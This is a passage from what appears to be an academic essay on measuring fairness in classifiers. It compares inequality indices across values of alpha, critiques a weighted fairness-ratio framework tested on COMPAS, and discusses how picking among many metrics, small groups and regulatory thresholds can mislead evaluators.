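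How much of this carries over to classifiers depends on the benefit function. Exposure can take many values, but the label-based rule allows only 0, 1 and 2. If two methods approve the same number of applicants from the same pool, their mean benefits are equal, and the method with more errors gives more applicants a benefit of 0 and more a benefit of 2. By the transfer principle, its benefits are then more unequal at every alpha. Alpha can change the size of the difference and the split by group, but not which method is more unequal overall.

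Rankings can still reverse when selection rates differ. Suppose one lender wrongly refuses 10 per cent of applicants and makes no other errors, while another wrongly refuses 5 per cent and wrongly approves 20 per cent. The second is slightly more equal at alpha = 1 (0.101 against 0.105), but the first is more equal at alpha = 2 (0.056 against 0.086). Comparing methods at the same selection rate therefore makes the choice of alpha much less important, at least under this rule.

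### Combining eight measures

Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, take a different approach, in which the people affected choose how much weight each measure gets. All their measures are ratios. The simplest divides the average predicted probability in the disadvantaged group by the average in the advantaged group, so 1 means parity. Three choices between two options produce eight versions:

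- The ratio can compare group averages, or it can compare matched pairs of people from different groups and average the results.
- It can accept existing differences in qualifications as legitimate, or treat them as the result of injustice. For matched pairs, the second option shifts one group's qualification scores so that both groups have the same average before matching.
- It can cover everybody, or only people whose true label is positive.

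To match people, Rahman and colleagues predict the outcome from one feature they consider relatively fair, such as education in the Adult data or prior offences in COMPAS. They pair each member of the smaller group with the person in the larger group whose prediction is closest. The classifier then minimises

$$L - \lambda\sum_{m=1}^{8} w_m R_m,$$

where *L* is the prediction loss, $R_m$ is one of the eight ratios, $w_m$ is its weight and $\lambda$ sets the importance of fairness as a whole.

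In one case study on COMPAS, they assumed that public safety advocates would favour the ratio for matched pairs of people who reoffended, and that civil rights organisations would favour the ratio of group averages for everybody. These preferences came from their reading of the literature, not from asking anyone. With $\lambda$ = 3, shifting the weight gave these results:

| Weight on matched pairs, group averages | Matched-pair ratio | Group ratio | Accuracy |
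|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 92.6% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 95.7% |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 96.3% |

The two measures move in opposite directions, so choosing the weights requires a compromise. But the accuracy is implausibly high for COMPAS, where the classifiers trained by Speicher and colleagues reached 65 to 67 per cent. Some of the features may have contained information about the outcome, in which case we would learn little about real predictions from the size of the trade-off.

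The matched-pair ratio also doesn't measure individual inequality. It never compares two people in the same group, so it can't detect a lender treating one of them better than the other. Differences between pairs can also cancel out. If two pairs have ratios of 0.5 and 1.5, the average is 1, which counts as perfect parity. The framework is useful for making people state their priorities, but an evaluator would still need to add an inequality index.

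### Objections to reporting more

One objection is that more measures give a developer more chances to pick a flattering one. Three values of alpha, two benefit functions and four groupings produce 24 between-group components. If someone runs 20 independent tests on two equally fair methods, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one test will show a difference. The choice of groups can also change the result. Fairlearn's guide gives the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where men were more likely than women to get in overall. When the data were split by department, four of the 85 departments showed bias against women and six showed bias against men.

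An evaluator can better guard against this problem by naming one main benefit function, alpha and set of groups before seeing any results, then publishing all the others as secondary findings. Reporting fewer measures doesn't solve it, because a developer can choose which few to report from the many available (about 70 in AIF360 alone, according to Das and colleagues).

Disparities are harder to measure in small groups. If a test set contains 30 deserving members of a minority and the classifier approves 24 of them, the true positive rate is 80 per cent, but a 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 66 to 94 per cent. A method could therefore appear to close a ten-point gap by luck. Finer groupings widen the intervals and raise the between-group share of inequality that chance alone would produce. Leaving small groups out would hide the people most at risk, so the evaluator should report each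 group's size and interval, and collect more data where the interval is too wide to support a decision. Overall inequality is less affected by small groups because it uses everyone in the test set and doesn't depend on how they are grouped.

Finally, a regulator may need one number to decide whether a system is acceptable, but a threshold designed for one setting can be misused in another. Under the 80 per cent rule in US employment law, selecting one group at less than 80 per cent of the rate of the most-selected group is only preliminary evidence of discrimination, and a court still has to examine the cause. Fairlearn's guide warns that developers often treat the same threshold as a general test of fairness, although it has no validity outside that setting. A weighted sum of ratios, like the one Rahman and colleagues use, would also give a single number, but a developer could improve it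 by lowering the better-off group's average. An inequality index under the label-based rule can improve if the system approves everyone.

A regulator could instead limit the group gap and require that no group's selection rate fall. Of the three routes in the table, only correcting the two wrongful refusals in B would pass. But this requirement can make parity impossible when places are scarce, as with the lender's 20 loans. The regulator would then have to accept either a lower selection rate for one group or the remaining gap.
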